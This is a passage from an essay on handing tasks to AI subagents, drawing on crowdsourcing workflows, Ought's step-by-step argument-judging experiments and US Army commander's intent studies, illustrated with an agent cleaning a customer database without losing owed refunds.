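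This workflow suits shortening because nearly everyone who asks for a shorter paragraph wants fewer words with the same meaning, so the designers could build that goal into the steps for all users. Writers still make the decisions that vary from one writer to another: they choose the final length with a slider and decide whether to remove whole arguments.

Soylent also accepts custom requests. The form shows the writer what a worker will see, suggests giving an example of the desired result, and offers a trial on one sentence or paragraph. A trial might also help with the database clean-up. If the agent tried step 4 on 50 randomly chosen customers from the 6,000 inactive ones, there would be about an even chance of including somebody who is owed a refund, though the manager would still have to notice the refund.

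Soylent's designers decided how to split the work. Turkomatic, a system that Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann described in 2012, had crowd workers divide the job instead, which is closer to what an orchestrator does. Workers who planned without supervision were only partly successful, and quality improved substantially when requesters intervened in the planning and the work. This supports showing the manager a plan before any subtask runs. However, requesters could correct poor work as well as misunderstandings, so the improvement doesn't show how often workers had misread the request.

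### When the plan has to change

A workflow designed in advance can also stop suiting the job partway through. In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) studied crowd workers on complex projects and argued that fixed workflows prevent the changes such projects need.

1Cademy's *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting* (2021), a set of study notes on this research, explains that workers sometimes identified a better solution but couldn't adopt it because the workflow didn't allow it. The workflow also let people complete each step alone, which encouraged them to think about their own step rather than the final product. In teams organized around roles, people could talk to each other and change course together.

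The agent that finds €140 in a customer's credit column could get stuck in the same way if the workflow accepts only a list of deleted records.

Bernstein was also the first author of *Soylent*, and the two papers describe different kinds of work rather than opposing positions. In Stanford News' *Stanford researchers develop crowdsourcing software to convene rapid, on-demand 'flash organizations'*, he says that open-ended goals "cannot be broken down into thousands of independent parts" because they require replanning along the way.

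Larger parts and more skilled workers may help. In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues linked paid experts through a sequence of modular tasks, with software managing the handoffs. These teams needed half the work time of teams that managed themselves. This is evidence against abandoning structure altogether, although work time doesn't show whether the results were closer to what the requesters wanted. 1Cademy's *Implications for Future Design (How Crowdsourcing Workflows Constrain Complex Work)* (2021) likewise concludes that future systems need to balance structure and flexibility.

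The researchers' proposals for existing platforms, as 1Cademy's *Supporting Adaptation in Existing Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2021) lists them, would also make sense for agents:

- Give workers a panic button for when the task design seems wrong.
- Let later workers send a task back to an earlier stage.
- Hire a project manager to respond to these warnings and requests.
- Tell workers how the workflow fits together and what it assumes.

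In the database clean-up, the agent on step 4 might notice that some refunds disappeared during the merge. The second proposal would let it send the merged table back to step 1. Without that option, the agent might do best to stop, since the worst thing it could do is carry on with a damaged table.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

Crowd workers in these systems could usually see enough to do their own step. The research organization Ought studied how far people could get with much less context. Its experiments tested factored cognition, the idea that a group can solve a difficult problem when each person sees only a small part of it. Evans, one of the researchers, explained that the experiments used people and no machine learning, but aimed to assess proposals for supervising AI, such as debate, where a person judges arguments between AI systems.

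In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) divided the job of judging claims about film reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from smaller claims, each supported by quotes. A second expert added quotes that might undermine the argument.

Each judge saw one step of the argument, without the review or the other steps, and estimated how likely the claim in that step was to be true. At least four people judged each step. The system accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

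| What the judges worked from | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Smaller claims, each with quotes | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Accuracy was higher with the full arguments than with the claim alone, but these figures are inflated because Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data, separately for each row. When it used the median judgment and required at least 75% confidence, accuracy on the full arguments fell to 55%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. Ought also couldn't tell whether the difference between the second and third rows was real, so the experiment doesn't show that dividing the argument further helped.

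The mistakes are more informative. Suppose $S$ is a false claim, $q$ is a short quote, and $t$ is the full review. Ought found many cases that fit this pattern:

$$P(S \mid q) > 0.6 \qquad P(S \mid q,t) < 0.1$$

One claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The claim looks likely from the supporting quotes alone, which called the characters "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer was mocking immature adults. Anyone who has read the whole review would find the claim very unlikely, because various remarks made the characters' age clear, including one that a character had graduated from college. The second expert couldn't fit this evidence into a 200-character quote. A review might be 5,000 characters long, with the relevant context spread throughout.

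Judges also had trouble noticing when key evidence was missing. Under one set of rules, the system accepted nine false claims, and in eight of these cases the judges had overlooked this problem. In one example, the claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world. The smaller claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread, but not that the politics were the reason for the excitement. The reviewer actually cared about the film's artistic treatment of history.

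Judges also made the opposite error and rejected some claims that were true. This happened when a reviewer implied something over several paragraphs without stating it, because a few short quotes couldn't convey the overall effect.

Ought concluded that the method could distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones but was brittle, partly because judges disagreed so much. It suggested simpler steps, larger arguments, and rebuttals that could explain a flaw in words, but hadn't tested these changes. Its own employees wrote the claims and chose ones that suited the method, so results on other claims might be worse. The judges also never had to work out what a requester wanted, so the experiment is evidence only about checking work in pieces. It suggests that reviewers who each saw only one step would find it hard to catch a condition missing from every subtask, such as the refunds.

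### Orders that include a purpose

Armies often have to divide work among people who may later be unable to check with their superiors. US Army orders therefore include the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the situation it should bring about. Subordinates should be able to act on this statement when the plan no longer applies.

*Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* (Shattuck, 2000) reports a test of how well this works in four active-duty battalions. Each battalion commander received an order to defend a sector and prepare for a counterattack, then spent a week writing a battalion order with a statement of intent. Each battalion's four company commanders took another week to write their own orders and briefed the battalion commander on them.

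An investigator then wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, the companies couldn't complete their missions but could still achieve the battalion commander's larger objectives. In the other, they had completed their missions easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders first said how they expected their subordinates to respond, then judged the actual responses.

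Each of the 16 company commanders made two decisions, one per report, for a total of 32. The battalion commanders judged that 17 of them (53%) matched their intent. In three of those 17, the company commander had misinterpreted the situation and chosen the expected action by coincidence. In three others, the decision differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander accepted it because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines." Excluding all six leaves 11 matches out of 32, or 34%.

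The lower figure may be too strict. A subordinate can serve a purpose in a way the commander didn't predict, so the three different but accepted decisions might reasonably count as successes. But even the higher figure is low for trained officers who had a week to study a written order. The result also suggests a limit to plan approval, since the battalion commanders had heard their subordinates' plans and still didn't always agree with them about what to do when those plans stopped working.

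Company commanders who matched the intent cited the intent statement and said they would coordinate with neighboring units. Those who didn't match it generally didn't mention the statement. Some kept to their assigned mission even when an event elsewhere threatened the larger goal. Others made tactical mistakes or misjudged the available information, so the mismatches include execution errors as well as misinterpretations. In some cases, the two commanders disagreed about what a standard military term such as "delay" meant.

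All the battalion orders included a statement of intent, so the study can't show how much worse the officers would have done without one. The successful officers may also have been more careful readers in general. A stronger reason to state a purpose is that steps don't tell a subordinate what to do once they become impossible. Shattuck points out that nobody needs the intent statement if the battle goes according to plan. A benchmark in which every planned step works is therefore likely to underestimate the value of telling subagents the purpose.

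Writing a useful statement of intent is hard, though. The same article describes a brigade commander who took pride in his but filled one mostly with instructions for each unit. When a battalion commander later asked for clarification, the brigade commander's reply was much shorter and arguably clearer. He said, in effect, that another force couldn't get through unless this battalion succeeded.

Too little instruction also causes trouble. During Israel's 1956 Sinai campaign, General Moshe Dayan gave commanders a destination, a route and a deadline, and left most other decisions to them. Once, a brigade watched while two others fought to capture an objective. The brigades knew the purpose, but that wasn't enough for them to coordinate. The same was true of the subagents in Yan's Flappy Bird example.

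The article recommends a drill based on the experiment. A commander and each subordinate separately explain what they would do in an invented situation, then compare their reasoning. A developer could try this with agents by describing a customer who has no recent orders and €50 in credit, then asking the subagent that handles step 4 what it would do. If it would delete the record, the developer can correct the prompt before the subagent touches any data. The drill helps only with situations that someone thinks to invent.

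### Where people and language models differ

Some of these problems affect models about as much as people. For example, a short quote leaves out the rest of the review whoever reads it. But a model can easily read all 5,000 characters, so a developer has no reason to copy Ought's limits for a document of that size. Missing context is still a problem when the source is too long for any one agent to use well.

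Other findings depend on how people behave. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) draws on 107 papers and adapts crowd methods to language models for three tasks, including text shortening. Find-Fix-Verify relies on agreement between independent workers, but copies of one model may all misread a request in the same way. Some controls for lazy workers may be unnecessary, because a model isn't trying to get paid for as little effort as possible.

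People can also ask for help. An employee told to delete inactive customers can call the finance team, and may do so just because deleting records feels risky. Agents in Huang and colleagues' experiments rarely asked when a constraint was missing, and a subagent may have nobody to ask. The army study is a useful comparison because it shows how often competent people can misjudge intent when they have to rely on a written order.

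Colleagues also share background knowledge. The officers shared a doctrine but still disagreed about some of its terms. Two subagents built from the same model may use general terms more consistently than two strangers. But they wouldn't know from that how this retailer records a refund, which an employee on its finance team would probably know without looking it up.

Finally, people carry over experience from one task to the next. Cai, Iqbal and Teevan (2016), in *Chain Reactions*, found that participants finished simple writing microtasks faster after doing another of the same type. People can also remember details that nobody thought to put in a handoff. A clerk who merged the customer records on Monday might remember some odd refunds when asked to delete old accounts on Tuesday, whereas a new subagent has only its handoff note.
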